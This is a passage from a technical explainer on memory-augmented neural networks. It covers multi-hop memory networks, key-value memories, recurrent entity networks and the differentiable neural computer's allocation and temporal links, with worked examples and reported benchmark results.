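The network then searches the same sentences again with the new query. After the last hop, it multiplies the final query by another trained matrix to get a score for each possible answer. Every step is differentiable, so training can use the error in the answer to adjust the weights used in all the hops, and it needs only questions and answers.

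Each hop can have its own matching and output matrices, but hops usually share some of them to reduce the number of weights. In one arrangement, each hop's output matrix is also the next hop's matching matrix. In the other, every hop uses the same pair, which makes the design a kind of recurrent network that steps through hops instead of the words of a text.

### A two-hop question by hand

Suppose the memory contains "John picked up the football", "John went to the playground" and "Mary went to the kitchen", and the question is "Where is the football?" To keep the arithmetic simple, each vector has five entries, which stand for football, John, Mary, playground and kitchen. The query starts as (5, 0, 0, 0, 0).

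For the first hop, let each sentence's matching vector have a 1 for each of these words that the sentence contains. The three sentences then score 5, 0 and 0, so the first gets nearly all the weight. Let each output vector have a 5 for the person its sentence names. The weighted average of the output vectors is 4.97 for John and 0.03 for Mary. Adding this to the query gives (5, 4.97, 0.03, 0, 0), which matches sentences that mention John as well as those that mention the football.

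But the query still contains the word "football", so with the same matching vectors the first sentence would score 9.97 and the second only 4.97, and the network would retrieve the first sentence again. The second hop therefore needs different matching vectors, in which "football" counts as −1 instead of 1 and the places count as 0. The scores become −0.03, 4.97 and 0.03.

| Stored sentence | Weight, first hop | Weight, second hop |
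|---|---|---|
| John picked up the football | 0.987 | 0.007 |
| John went to the playground | 0.007 | 0.986 |
| Mary went to the kitchen | 0.007 | 0.007 |

If each output vector in the second hop has a 5 in the entry for the place its sentence names, the network reads 4.93 for the playground and 0.04 for the kitchen, and answers "playground". A single hop would have found only the first sentence, which doesn't name a place.

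The entries in a trained network don't have such clear meanings, but the weights can look similar. Sukhbaatar and colleagues show a story in which John takes the milk and then moves to the hallway, with distracting sentences in between. Their three-hop network was trained without labels showing which sentences were relevant. When asked where the milk was, it gave "John took the milk there" a weight of 0.88 in the first hop and 1.00 in the second, and gave "John moved to the hallway" a weight of 1.00 in the third.

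### Word order and sentence order

The example ignores order, which a network that simply adds up word vectors cannot detect. "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" contain the same words. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore multiply each entry of a word's vector by

l = (1 − j/J) − (k/d)(1 − 2j/J)

where j is the word's position in a sentence of J words and k is the entry's position in a vector of d entries. In the early entries, the first words of the sentence count most; in the late entries, the last words do. For the last entry of a four-word sentence, for instance, the multipliers are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On the task with the bedroom questions, this cut the error from 32.0% to 3.8% with 1,000 training examples.

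The order of the sentences also matters, because a later event can change the answer. The network adds a trained vector to each sentence based on how far back it is from the question, so the last sentence of a story always gets the same vector. This gives the network some of the location-based addressing that the Neural Turing Machine gets from shifts, without needing sharpening.

### What labels and hops contributed

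Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared their network with two others. One was the extended memory network from the bAbI paper, which was trained with labels. The other was a version of the hard-choice network trained without labels, which instead used the rule of thumb that each sentence chosen should share a word with the question, the previous sentence or the answer.

| Network | Error, 1,000 examples | Tasks failed | Error, 10,000 examples | Tasks failed |
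|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard choice with labels | 6.7% | 4 | 3.2% | 2 |
| End-to-end memory network | 12.4% | 11 | 4.2% | 3 |
| Hard choice without labels | 40.2% | 18 | 39.2% | 17 |
| LSTM | 51.3% | 20 | 36.4% | 16 |

Trained without labels, the hard-choice network was little better than an LSTM, and ten times as much data hardly helped it. The soft version recovered most of the lost accuracy. With 1,000 examples, its error was still nearly twice that of the hard-choice network trained with labels, but with 10,000 the difference was only one percentage point.

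The 4.2% figure comes from a larger network with an extra nonlinear step after each hop. These changes cut the error on route finding from 66.5% to 2.3%, but raised it from 0.4% to 51.8% on task 16, where trained networks tend to end up guessing. Results also varied so much with the random starting point that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

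They measured the effect of hops with networks trained on all 20 tasks at once:

| Error | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 1,000 examples | 25.8% | 15.6% | 13.3% |
| All tasks, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 10.9% | 7.9% |
| Two supporting facts, 10,000 examples | 62.0% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Three supporting facts, 10,000 examples | 80.0% | 15.8% | 14.0% |

The second hop made by far the most difference. On questions that needed two facts, a one-hop network had an error of 62.0% whether it trained on 1,000 examples or 10,000, so the limit came from its design rather than a shortage of data. The case for a third hop is weaker, because adding one helped only slightly on questions that needed three facts. Task 16 accounts for about three-quarters of the average gain from the third hop with 10,000 examples and all of it with 1,000. That task does require three facts (that Greg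 is a swan, that Lily is a swan and that Lily is white), but its results also depend more on a lucky training run than those of any other task.

### Predicting the next word

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also used the network as a language model, which predicts the next word of a text. Each memory location held one of the preceding words, and a fixed vector replaced the question. Language models are usually evaluated by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

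On Text8, a collection of Wikipedia text, the memory network's perplexity was 187 with two hops and 147 with seven, compared with 154 for an LSTM. On the smaller Penn Treebank collection, the best version, with seven hops and a memory of 200 words, reached 111, compared with 115 for the LSTM. These gains are modest, and the Text8 figures come from a single training run. Extra hops helped more than extra memory. With six hops, enlarging the memory from 25 words to 150 lowered the Text8 perplexity only from 163 to 154.

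Some hops put most of their weight on the most recent words, and others spread it over the whole memory. A network that attends to earlier words in this way closely resembles a transformer, and *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) describes it as an early example of self-attention.

### Reading documents with separate keys and values

Answering questions about real documents turned out to be much harder than answering bAbI's. The end-to-end network can only choose from a fixed list of answers, so when answers had several words, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had to list every combination as a single word. In *Long-Term Memory Networks for Question Answering*, Ma, Chitta and colleagues (2017) attached an LSTM that could produce longer answers. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the combined network's answers exactly matched the correct ones only 10.6% of the time, against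 8.3% for an LSTM alone. They trained it on just 1,248 questions, but they also found that it struggled to identify the supporting facts when sentences were long and the vocabulary was large.

Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, changed what each location holds. In the end-to-end network, the matching vector and the output vector come from the same sentence. In a key-value memory network, they can come from different pieces of text. Engineers choose a key that is likely to resemble the question and a value that is likely to resemble the answer. The network matches its query against the keys and returns a weighted average of the values:

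p(i) = softmax(q · key(i))

o = Σ p(i) value(i)

It then adds o to the query, multiplies the sum by a trained matrix and starts the next hop. If every key is the same as its value, the model is an end-to-end memory network.

The opening of the Wikipedia article on *Blade Runner*, for example, lists Harrison Ford among the film's stars. The network can store a few words around Ford's name as the key and the article's title as the value. The question "What did Harrison Ford star in?" then matches the key, and the network reads out the title even if the key doesn't contain it. To avoid comparing the question with every entry, the network first uses an index to select entries that share a fairly uncommon word with the question.

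Miller and colleagues tested the network on WikiMovies, a set of about 100,000 questions about films that it could answer from three different sources. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the network's first choice was correct.

| Source of facts | Memory network | Key-value memory network |
|---|---|---|
| Database made by people | 78.5% | 93.9% |
| Database extracted from Wikipedia by software | 63.4% | 68.3% |
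| Wikipedia articles | 69.9% | 76.2% |

Separating keys from values helped with every source. Reading the articles directly also worked better than first extracting a database from them, probably because the extraction lost or garbled many facts. But much of the improvement depended on what the engineers chose to store. In development tests on the articles, a key-value network that stored whole sentences was right 52.4% of the time. Storing short windows of text, with the central name as the value, raised this to 66.8%, and adding the article titles raised it to 74.1%.

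To find out why the articles were harder to use than the database, Miller and colleagues turned the database into artificial articles. Writing each fact as a sentence of a fixed form cut accuracy from 93.9% to 82.9%. Replacing some film titles with "it" cut accuracy further to 76.0%, about the same as for the real articles.

The network also did well on WikiQA, where the task is to pick the sentence that answers a question. Its mean average precision, which is 1 when the right sentences always come first, was 0.707, compared with 0.517 for an ordinary memory network and 0.706 for the best earlier method.

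### Facts that change

A read-only store keeps sentences that later events have made false, so the network needs information about their order to tell which ones still hold. In the 2014 experiments, a network that searched its memory once and lacked this information correctly answered 21.9% of a set of questions about where characters were. When Weston and colleagues added features showing which of two sentences was older, it correctly answered 60.8%, and with a second search it answered all of them correctly. A read-only store can therefore handle a changed fact if a new sentence states the new value and the network can tell that this sentence came later.

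A read-only network struggles more when each sentence changes a fact without restating it. Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, tested this with two agents on a 10-by-10 grid. In one story, an agent starts at (9,7), faces north, moves 2, faces east, moves 1, faces south and moves 5. It ends at (10,4), but this position is not given in any sentence. The network has to find all seven sentences when it gets the question and combine them in the right order.

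Their recurrent entity network has a writable memory, so it can update an agent's position after every move. It has a small number of locations, usually between 5 and 20, each with a fixed key learned in training and a content vector that changes as the network reads. For every new sentence s, each location j calculates a gate between 0 and 1:

g(j) = σ(s · content(j) + s · key(j))

The gate controls how much new information the network adds to that location. The network then rescales the content to length 1, which weakens what was there before. For example, if the content is (1, 0) and the network adds (0, 1), the result is (0.71, 0.71).

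Henaff and colleagues illustrate the two parts of the gate with the sentences "Mary picked up the ball" and "Mary went to the garden". The first sentence matches the keys for Mary and the ball, so the network updates both memory locations and records in the ball's location that Mary has it. The second sentence does not mention the ball, but it matches the content of the ball's memory location, which now includes Mary. The network can therefore record immediately that the ball is in the garden. An end-to-end memory network would make this connection only when asked about the ball, and would need a second hop.

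On the grid test, the difference in error was very large:

| Network | 10-step story | 20-step story | 40-step story |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end memory network | 9.0% | 63.3% | 89.6% |
| LSTM | 0% | 15.7% | 22.6% |
| Recurrent entity network | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are the best of five training runs for each network. The end-to-end network had nearly as many hops as the story had steps, so in principle it could have looked up every move. But training so many hops may itself have been difficult. Even the LSTM, which has no external memory, did much better, because it too could update its state as it read.

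On bAbI with 10,000 examples, the recurrent entity network was the first to pass all 20 tasks. Its average error was 0.5%, compared with 4.2% for the end-to-end memory network and 3.8% for the differentiable neural computer. But with 1,000 examples, the entity network failed 15 tasks and had an average error of 29.6%, while the end-to-end network failed 11 and averaged 13.9%. Learning what to update seems to take more data than learning what to look up. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) reports that the entity network did less well on ProPara, another test of tracking a changing world.

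Overwriting memory makes it harder to answer questions about the past. To say where the apple was before the kitchen, a network needs a location that is no longer current. A read-only store still has the old sentence, but a network that updates its memory has the earlier location only if its updates preserved it. This may be why the recurrent entity network's highest error on the 10,000-example tasks, 4.1%, came on the task that asks such questions, where the end-to-end network's error was 2.1%.

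## Allocating memory and following write order: the differentiable neural computer

The recurrent entity network writes to a small set of locations, each with its own fixed key. A network that can write anywhere has the harder task of finding room for new information without overwriting information still in use. The differentiable neural computer addresses this problem by changing how the heads of the Neural Turing Machine find locations, while keeping the heads themselves, the controller and the memory matrix.

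### What the Neural Turing Machine lacked

Graves and colleagues (2016) describe three drawbacks of the earlier Neural Turing Machine. One is that nothing in its design prevents one stored sequence from overwriting another. Suppose it writes a list from location 1 onwards, then jumps to location 40 and starts a second. If it later returns to the first list and extends it past 39 items, it will overwrite the second.

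The Neural Turing Machine also has no way to mark a location as free. A head can erase an old item, but the machine keeps no record of which items it has finished using, so the controller has to learn to track this. That gets harder as a long input fills the memory.

Finally, the network can recover the order in which it stored things only from their positions. If a head writes to locations 5, 6 and 7 and then jumps to 90, it can later step from 5 to 7, but nothing indicates that 90 came next.

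The differentiable neural computer keeps one record of how full each memory location is and another of the order in which it wrote to them. It uses these records instead of shifts between neighbouring locations. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) describes the records as the design's two innovations.

### The order of events in a time step

As in the Neural Turing Machine, the controller starts each time step by producing the numbers that control the memory. With 20 numbers in each location and one read head, it produces 88, slightly fewer than the 92 that a Neural Turing Machine with one read head and one write head would need. Fixed formulas use earlier reads and writes to calculate which locations are free and which location was written after another, so the controller doesn't have to specify either.

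The system then does the following:

1. It updates its record of how full each location is.
2. It chooses where to write, and writes.
3. It updates its record of the writing order.
4. It chooses where to read, and reads.

The final output combines the controller's output with the vectors the heads have just read. An answer can therefore use information read in the same time step, although the controller doesn't receive those vectors until the next step.

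The differentiable neural computer has one write head and usually several read heads. The write head finds locations by their content and by whether they are free, while the read heads find them by their content and by the order in which they were written. In the Neural Turing Machine, both kinds of head find locations in the same way.

In the formulas below, w(i) is location i's weight in the write weighting, and q(i) is its weight in a read head's weighting. An arrow assigns the value on its right to the quantity on its left.

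### Freeing locations and measuring usage

Each read head has a free gate f, a number between 0 and 1 that the controller sets. It determines whether the system can reuse the locations that this head read at the previous step. The system first calculates how much of each location to retain:

ψ(i) = Π (1 − f q(i))

The product runs over the read heads, each with its own f and q. If a head read a location with a weight of 0.9 and its free gate is 1, the retention ψ is 0.1. If the free gate is 0, the retention is 1. Because the formula multiplies the heads' contributions, a single head can free a location even when the other heads' free gates are 0.

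The usage of each location, u(i), starts at 0 and changes at every step:

u(i) ← [u(i) + w(i) − u(i) w(i)] ψ(i)

Here w is the write weighting from the previous step. The bracketed term raises the usage after a write but never above 1. For example, a location with usage 0.5 that receives a write with weight 0.8 ends up with usage 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.9. If a head then reads it with weight 0.9 and a free gate of 1, the usage falls to 0.09.

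Usage falls only through the free gates, which act only on locations that a head has just read, so the controller can't free an item without reading it first. This suits tasks that use each item once, but an item that never becomes relevant takes up space until the end of the episode unless the network reads it just to release it.

### Allocating a location

To find space for new information, the system sorts the locations from least to most used and gives each one an allocation weight:

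a(i) = (1 − u(i)) Π u(j)

The product runs over all locations j that come before i in the sorted order, so location i gets a large weight only if it is fairly empty and all the emptier ones are nearly full.

Suppose three locations have usages of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Location 2 is the emptiest and gets 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. Location 3 comes next and gets 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Location 1 gets 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.01. If the network writes with exactly these weights and frees nothing, the usages and the next set of allocation weights are as follows:

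| Location | Usage | Allocation weight | Usage after the write | Next allocation weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The first set of weights adds up to 0.91 and the second to 0.58. As the memory fills, new writes get weaker and a larger share of each one falls on locations that are already in use. When every usage is 1, all the allocation weights are 0, and the controller has to free a location before it can allocate one for new data.

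The formula gives a weight of 1 to the first empty location in the sorted order. Because that location's usage is 0, the product is 0 for every location after it, so the whole item goes to one place. A simpler rule would divide the weight in proportion to how empty each location is, but in a memory with 100 empty locations this would spread a new item over all of them.

Sorting brings back a mild form of the problem with hard choices. Two locations with usages of 0.49 and 0.51 (and none emptier) get allocation weights of 0.51 and 0.24. If a tiny change reverses their order, the weights suddenly swap. Graves and colleagues ignore these jumps when they calculate gradients, because the jumps do not seem to affect learning. Google's *addressing.py* (2017), the part of DeepMind's published code that handles addressing, also leaves the effect of writes on usage out of the gradient. Training can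 still adjust when the controller frees a location, but it cannot take into account how writing to one location changes which locations are free later.

### Choosing where to write

The write head combines the allocation weights with an ordinary content lookup:

w(i) = g [h a(i) + (1 − h) c(i)]

Here c(i) is the weight the lookup gives location i, h is the allocation gate and g is the write gate. The controller sets each gate to a value between 0 and 1. When both are 1, the head writes to the freest location. When h is 0 and g is 1, it writes to the location that best matches its key, which lets the network update an existing record. When g is 0, it writes nothing. A Neural Turing Machine can skip a write only by setting both its erase vector and its add vector to zero.

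With this weighting, the head erases old content and adds new content by the same formulas as in the Neural Turing Machine.

To test whether a network would learn to reuse memory, Graves and colleagues gave it ten random sequences to copy one after another. The sequences contained a total of 50 vectors, but the memory had only 10 locations. The controller was feedforward, so it could not keep the sequences in its own state. The trained network repeatedly reused the same locations. Its free gate was active while it read each sequence back, and its allocation gate was active while it stored the next one.

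### Recording the order of writes

The system records the order of its writes in the temporal link matrix, L, which has a row and a column for every location. The entry L(i, j) is close to 1 if location i was the next one written after location j, and close to 0 otherwise.

To update the matrix, the system needs to know which location it wrote to last. It keeps this information in a precedence weighting, p, which starts at 0. After each write, it first updates the links and then the precedence weighting:

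L(i, j) ← [1 − w(i) − w(j)] L(i, j) + w(i) p(j)

p(i) ← [1 − Σ w(j)] p(i) + w(i)

The factor in square brackets in the first formula weakens old links to and from the location the head has just written to. The last term adds a link to it from the location written to previously. Entries on the diagonal stay at 0, so no location links to itself. If the head writes nothing, every value of w is 0 and neither L nor p changes. The links therefore connect consecutive writes even when many time steps separate them.

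Suppose the network writes to locations 1, 3 and 2, in that order, each time with a weight of 1:

- After the first write there are no links, because nothing came before it, and p is (1, 0, 0).
- The second write sets L(3, 1) to 1 and p to (0, 0, 1).
- The third write sets L(2, 3) to 1 and p to (0, 1, 0). The link from 1 to 3 does not change, because the write involved neither of them.

The final matrix is:

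| | Written after 1 | Written after 2 | Written after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Location 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Location 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To follow the links from wherever a read head was at the previous step, the system multiplies the head's weighting by the matrix:

forward(i) = Σ L(i, j) q(j)

backward(i) = Σ L(j, i) q(j)

Both sums run over j. A head at location 1 has a q of (1, 0, 0), and its forward weighting is (0, 0, 1), which is location 3. From there, the forward weighting is (0, 1, 0), which is location 2. The head therefore visits locations 1, 3 and 2, the order in which the network wrote to them. The backward weighting takes it from 2 to 3 to 1. A Neural Turing Machine that stepped through the same memory one place at a time would visit 1, 2 and 3.

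Overwriting a location breaks the chain of links. If the network now writes to location 3 again, the formula removes the links from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 2, and adds one from 2 to 3. It doesn't link 1 to 2, so location 1 no longer leads anywhere. A network that updates a record in the middle of a stored sequence therefore loses the path through that sequence.

Graves and colleagues tested what the links contribute by training networks to copy sequences of up to 100 vectors, again with a feedforward controller. They ran 20 networks with the link matrix and 20 without it. In the networks with the matrix, the error fell abruptly when they learned a way of copying that also worked for longer sequences. Graves and colleagues concluded that a network can't easily solve the task without the matrix, since it has to recover the vectors in the right order.

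### Three ways to read

Each read head mixes the two directions with a content lookup:

q(i) ← π₁ backward(i) + π₂ c(i) + π₃ forward(i)

The three values of π, which Graves and colleagues call the read mode, are non-negative and add up to 1. The controller sets them separately for each read head at every step. If π₂ is 1, the head searches by content. If π₃ is 1, the head does not use its key and moves to the location written just after the one it last read. If π₁ is 1, it moves to the location written just before.

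In the example above, a head that has just read location 3 has a backward weighting of (1, 0, 0) and a forward weighting of (0, 1, 0). If its content lookup also finds location 3, and the read mode is 0.1 for backward, 0.2 for content and 0.7 for forward, its next weighting is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), so it reads mostly from location 2.

To replay a stored list, a head can find the first item by content and then move forward. The forward weighting starts from the previous step's read, so finding an item and moving to the next one takes two steps. A Neural Turing Machine can do both in one step because it shifts after the lookup.

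### Enlarging the memory after training

Adding locations adds no weights. The controller produces 88 numbers whether the memory has 10 locations or 10,000, and the formulas work for any number of locations, so engineers can train a network with one size of memory and run it with another. Pérez-Ortiz (2017), in *A bit-by-bit guide to the equations governing differentiable neural computers*, notes that they must also resize everything else that has an entry for each location, such as the usage record. The link matrix grows fastest because its size is the square of the number of locations.

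Graves and colleagues trained a network with 256 memory locations to follow routes through graphs (sets of points joined by labelled connections), then varied the sizes of the memory and the graph. The number of connections the network could handle rose with the number of locations, and the network seemed to use all the memory available, regardless of how much it had in training. They suggest that a system could in principle have unlimited memory if it added locations whenever the usage of every existing location passed a certain level.

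Later researchers found that enlarging a trained network's memory often fails. Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024), in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, trained networks with 200 memory locations to find shortest paths through graphs. When they expanded the memory to 1,000 locations, accuracy fell to nearly zero for graphs of every size, including those the networks had handled well before.

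They traced the failure to content lookup. Allocation picks a single free location however many there are, but in a lookup the combined weight of the poor matches grows with the memory. For example, with a key strength of 8 and a similarity of 0 for every other location, a perfect match gets 94% of the weight in a memory of 200 locations but only 75% in a memory of 1,000. The controller learned its key strengths with the smaller memory and does not adjust them for the larger one.

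Shamshoum and colleagues corrected this by dividing every key strength by a constant. For a memory five times larger, they found by trial that 0.65 worked well. In the example, this raises the key strength from 8 to 12.3 and the weight of the match to over 99%. The network could then handle much larger graphs, though it lost some accuracy on small ones. To avoid that loss, they started with the original memory, doubled it whenever the network had used more than 65% of it, and multiplied the constant by 0.85 each time. The controller's weights did not change, so the memory can be enlarged without retraining, as originally claimed, but the key strengths have to be rescaled.

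The controller can also cause problems. Ofner and Kern (2021), in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, suspected that on long inputs the state of an LSTM controller drifts into regions it never reached in training. To prevent this, they squeezed the LSTM's cell values into the range from −1 to 1 and added a training penalty that encouraged the controller to return to similar states. They trained networks with 50 memory locations on inputs of 5 to 15 items, then replaced the memory with one of 500 locations. The table shows the longest inputs on which ten trained networks had a median accuracy above 95%, before and after the memory was replaced.

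| Task | Ordinary LSTM controller | Feedforward controller | Constrained LSTM controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 17 → 10 | 41 → 0 | 39 → 150 |
| Sorting | 23 → 10 | 39 → 0 | 48 → 15 |
| Differences between successive numbers | 24 → 20 | 31 → 0 | 37 → 250 |
| Adding two binary sequences | 40 → 60 | 43 → 0 | 41 → 400 |

More memory usually made performance worse with an ordinary controller. The constrained controller used the extra space well on three of the four tasks. On sorting, its accuracy fell to about 90% but stayed there until the larger memory was nearly full. On three other tasks, no controller benefited from the larger memory.

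Drift in the controller's state can't be the whole explanation, because a feedforward controller has no state to drift and still did worst. Diluted lookups explain its failure more easily, since it depends entirely on what it reads from memory.

### Comparison with a computer's memory manager

Graves and colleagues modelled allocation on the free list, a standard way to manage a computer's memory. The computer keeps a list of available addresses, removes one when a program needs space, and returns it when the program releases it. The differentiable neural computer likewise tracks free locations, allocates one when the controller needs it, and frees it when the controller has finished with it. Because it allocates single locations from anywhere in the memory, it never needs a continuous block of free space, and stored lists can't run into each other as they grow.

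But a computer's memory manager allocates whole locations. In Pérez-Ortiz's example, the instruction x = 3 completely replaces the value of x and leaves every other variable unchanged. In the differentiable neural computer, a location can be 30% free, and a write can change several locations at once. Graves and colleagues say that interference is not an issue for their allocation method, but this is only true while there are empty locations. In the example with usages of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, one write replaces up to 10% of the contents of location 3. The write head can also bypass allocation and overwrite a location that it finds by content.

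A memory manager also gives the program an address, which the program can keep and use to return to the same place. The controller never receives an address, so it has to find an item again by its content or by following the temporal links. However, a stored item can contain the key to another item, and that key can substitute for an address. If one location holds "A leads to B" and another holds "B leads to C", the network can read the first and use B as its next key. It can therefore build branching structures such as family trees, which the temporal links can't represent by themselves because they record only a single order.

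Freeing a location makes the space available but does not erase its contents, much as in an ordinary computer. A conventional program would not normally read that location again before overwriting it, but a content lookup can still find the old item. This is one of several flaws that Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) tried to fix in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*.

Fixed formulas keep track of which memory locations are free and the order in which they were written. The network has to learn when to allocate, update and free locations, when to follow the links between them, and what to store. Tang and Xie (2026), in *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers*, point out that transformers, the networks behind current large language models, have no comparable way to choose where to write or to erase and reuse locations.

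### Parallels with the hippocampus

Graves and colleagues say they chose these mechanisms largely for computational reasons, but they note some "interesting parallels" with the hippocampus, a part of the mammalian brain that supports memory for events. They compare only what the two systems can do and did not test the network against brain data.

The network can store something in a single write, without the many small weight adjustments that training requires. Graves and colleagues compare this fast storage to long-term potentiation, a strengthening of the connections between neurons, in areas CA3 and CA1 of the hippocampus.

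Another parallel with the brain involves the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus known to support the growth of new neurons. Researchers have proposed that this growth makes the brain's representations sparser, so that each memory involves fewer neurons and the system can hold more memories. Graves and colleagues suggest that allocating unused memory locations, and concentrating each weighting on a few locations, "may provide similar facilities".

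Graves and colleagues also compare the temporal links to the way people remember lists. When people can recall items in any order, they still tend to recall them in the order they first saw or heard them, and this tendency depends on the hippocampus. One explanation is the temporal context model, which the researchers say bears "some similarity" to the way their network forms links.

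## What the DeepMind experiments of 2016 showed

Graves and colleagues described the differentiable neural computer in *Nature* in October 2016 and reported tests on questions about stories, routes through graphs and a puzzle with movable blocks. They concluded that it could solve structured tasks "inaccessible to neural networks without external read–write memory". Earlier that year, another DeepMind group had used a similar network to learn handwritten characters from a few examples.

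### Questions about stories

The first test used the 20 bAbI tasks. A single network learned all of them together from 10,000 questions per task, with nothing in the input to show which task a story came from. Its average error was 3.8%, and it failed two tasks. The best earlier network trained on all the tasks at once, an end-to-end memory network, had an average error of 7.5% and failed six.

The differentiable neural computer also had to learn where each fact began and ended, because it received its input one word at a time, whereas the memory network received each sentence as a unit. A dash marked each place where it had to supply a word of the answer. If John was carrying milk and an apple, two dashes followed the question, and the answer was marked correct only if both words were right.

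The 3.8% comes from the best of 20 training runs, and the average run did considerably worse. Graves and colleagues picked the best run by its error on stories held out from training. They also trained LSTMs and Neural Turing Machines on the same input, after a similar search for good settings, and the differentiable neural computer did much better than either.

### Training on random graphs

A bAbI sentence such as "John is in the playground" describes a labelled link between two things. In the graph tasks, the network received such links directly, as triples of a starting point, a connection and a destination (for example, Victoria, Victoria line northbound, Green Park). Each name was replaced by a number from 0 to 999, and the numbers changed from graph to graph, so the network could not learn facts about particular points during training.

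Graves and colleagues made each training graph by scattering points in a square and connecting each point to some of its nearest neighbours. The network received the triples one by one in random order, and then a question. After training, they tested it on a map of the interchange stations in central London, with 84 connections, and on an invented family tree with 54. The network had seen neither before, and its weights did not change during the tests.

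| Task | Question | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traversal | Where does this series of connections lead from this point? | Underground, seven steps | 98.8% |
| Shortest path | What is a shortest route between these two points? | Underground, four steps | 55.3% |
| Inference | Who is this person's maternal great uncle? | Family tree, four steps | 81.8% |

In the inference task, each relation was a label for a fixed sequence of two to five connections. The network had to work out these sequences from questions and answers in training, without ever receiving them. The 400 relations stayed the same from one graph to the next, so the network could learn them in its weights. When it named Freya's great uncle, it was therefore applying a definition learned in training to a family tree it had just stored.

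Training followed a curriculum, a series of lessons with gradually larger graphs and harder questions. On traversal, the network moved to the next lesson when it answered 90% of questions perfectly. After about a million examples, it averaged 98.8% accuracy on the last lesson, the same as on the Underground. The best LSTM that Graves and colleagues found in an extensive search never got past the first lesson, reaching 37% accuracy after almost two million examples.

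### One route through the Underground

Graves and colleagues traced how the network used its memory during one traversal of a part of the map with seven stations. The network first wrote each of the 18 connections to a separate memory location. It then received and stored the question, which consisted of a starting station, Victoria, and seven instructions about which line to take.

When the network had to answer, one of its two read heads followed the temporal links forwards to retrieve the instructions in the order they had arrived. The other searched by content, using the current station and the line to take as its key. The key didn't include the destination, but the matching location held the complete triple, so reading it supplied the next station.

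| Step | Line to take (first head) | Station in the key (second head) | Destination read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Victoria, north | Victoria | Green Park |
| 2 | Victoria, north | Green Park | Oxford Circus |
| 3 | Central, east | Oxford Circus | Tottenham Court Road |
| 4 | Northern, south | Tottenham Court Road | Leicester Square |
| 5 | Piccadilly, west | Leicester Square | Piccadilly Circus |
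| 6 | Bakerloo, north | Piccadilly Circus | Oxford Circus |
| 7 | Central, east | Oxford Circus | Tottenham Court Road |

The key must combine both pieces because neither is enough alone. Several connections leave Oxford Circus, and the Central line runs east from more than one station on the full map. The route also passes through Oxford Circus twice and uses the same stored connection each time, so the network must not free a location just because it has read it.

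The stored vectors cannot be read directly, so Graves and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 40,000 examples to recover each triple from the vector the network had written for it. They published the decoded key only for the last step, where it gave Oxford Circus, the Central line eastbound and no destination. The earlier keys in the table are those the network would need if it followed the same procedure. The weightings support this interpretation, since they show the first head moving through the instructions while the second jumps around the map.

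### Following a route and finding one

The network was far worse at finding a shortest path than at following directions, although it had more help. It had ten time steps without input to work out a route before it answered. While it answered, the researchers' program limited its choices to connections from the current station and fed its last move back to it. During training, an optimal route planner sometimes made the moves so that the network could train from good positions.

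If errors at each step were independent, 98.8% accuracy on seven-step traversals would mean about 99.8% accuracy per step. Per-step accuracy on four-step shortest paths would be about 86%. That is still much better than guessing, since random legal moves would find the shortest route about once in 81 attempts if three connections left each station and there was only one such route.

The difference probably comes from the need to search. In a traversal, every lookup is specified in the question, and the network needs only one per step. To find a shortest path, it has to follow connections that may lead nowhere, store where they led and detect when two partial routes meet. Graves and colleagues thought that their network did this by working outwards from both ends. With three connections at each station, exploring two steps from each end means checking up to 24 connections. Ten time steps may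 have been too few for this, a limit that Shamshoum and colleagues examined in 2024.

The 55.3% suggests that the network had learned part of a search procedure but could not search dependably, while the traversal score shows that it stored and retrieved information accurately. Journalists sometimes confused the two scores. Engelking's *An Artificial Neural Network Forms Its Own Memories*, in *Discover*, reported that the network found the optimal route 98.8% of the time, but that figure was the traversal score.

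### The block puzzle

Graves and colleagues named their puzzle Mini-SHRDLU after SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early program that moved blocks in response to typed instructions. The board is a three-by-three grid with up to six numbered blocks, stacked in columns. Each move transfers the top block of one column to another.

Before it could move any blocks, the network received up to ten goals, one constraint per time step. Each goal was named by a letter and had up to six constraints. One goal, called T, required block 6 below 2, 4 left of 1, 5 below 4, 6 right of 3, 5 left of 2 and 2 below 1. Only one arrangement fits, with 3, 5 and 4 in one column, from the bottom up, and 6, 2 and 1 in the column to its right. After the last goal, the network received the letter of one of them and had to carry it out. The letter could name any of the goals, so the network had to store them all.

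The network learned by reinforcement, without being shown correct moves. Its reward was the number of constraints currently satisfied, minus a small penalty for illegal moves. It also lost reward for undoing the goal after reaching it, and gained some for varying its moves, which encouraged exploration. During training, a second differentiable neural computer learned to predict future reward, and its predictions provided a baseline for measuring whether a move had turned out better or worse than expected.

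Graves and colleagues trained 20 differentiable neural computers and 20 LSTMs on a curriculum of 25 lessons. Only the differentiable neural computer completed it. The LSTM did not finish even the first lesson, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Deep Mind Boosts Memory to Navigate London Underground*.

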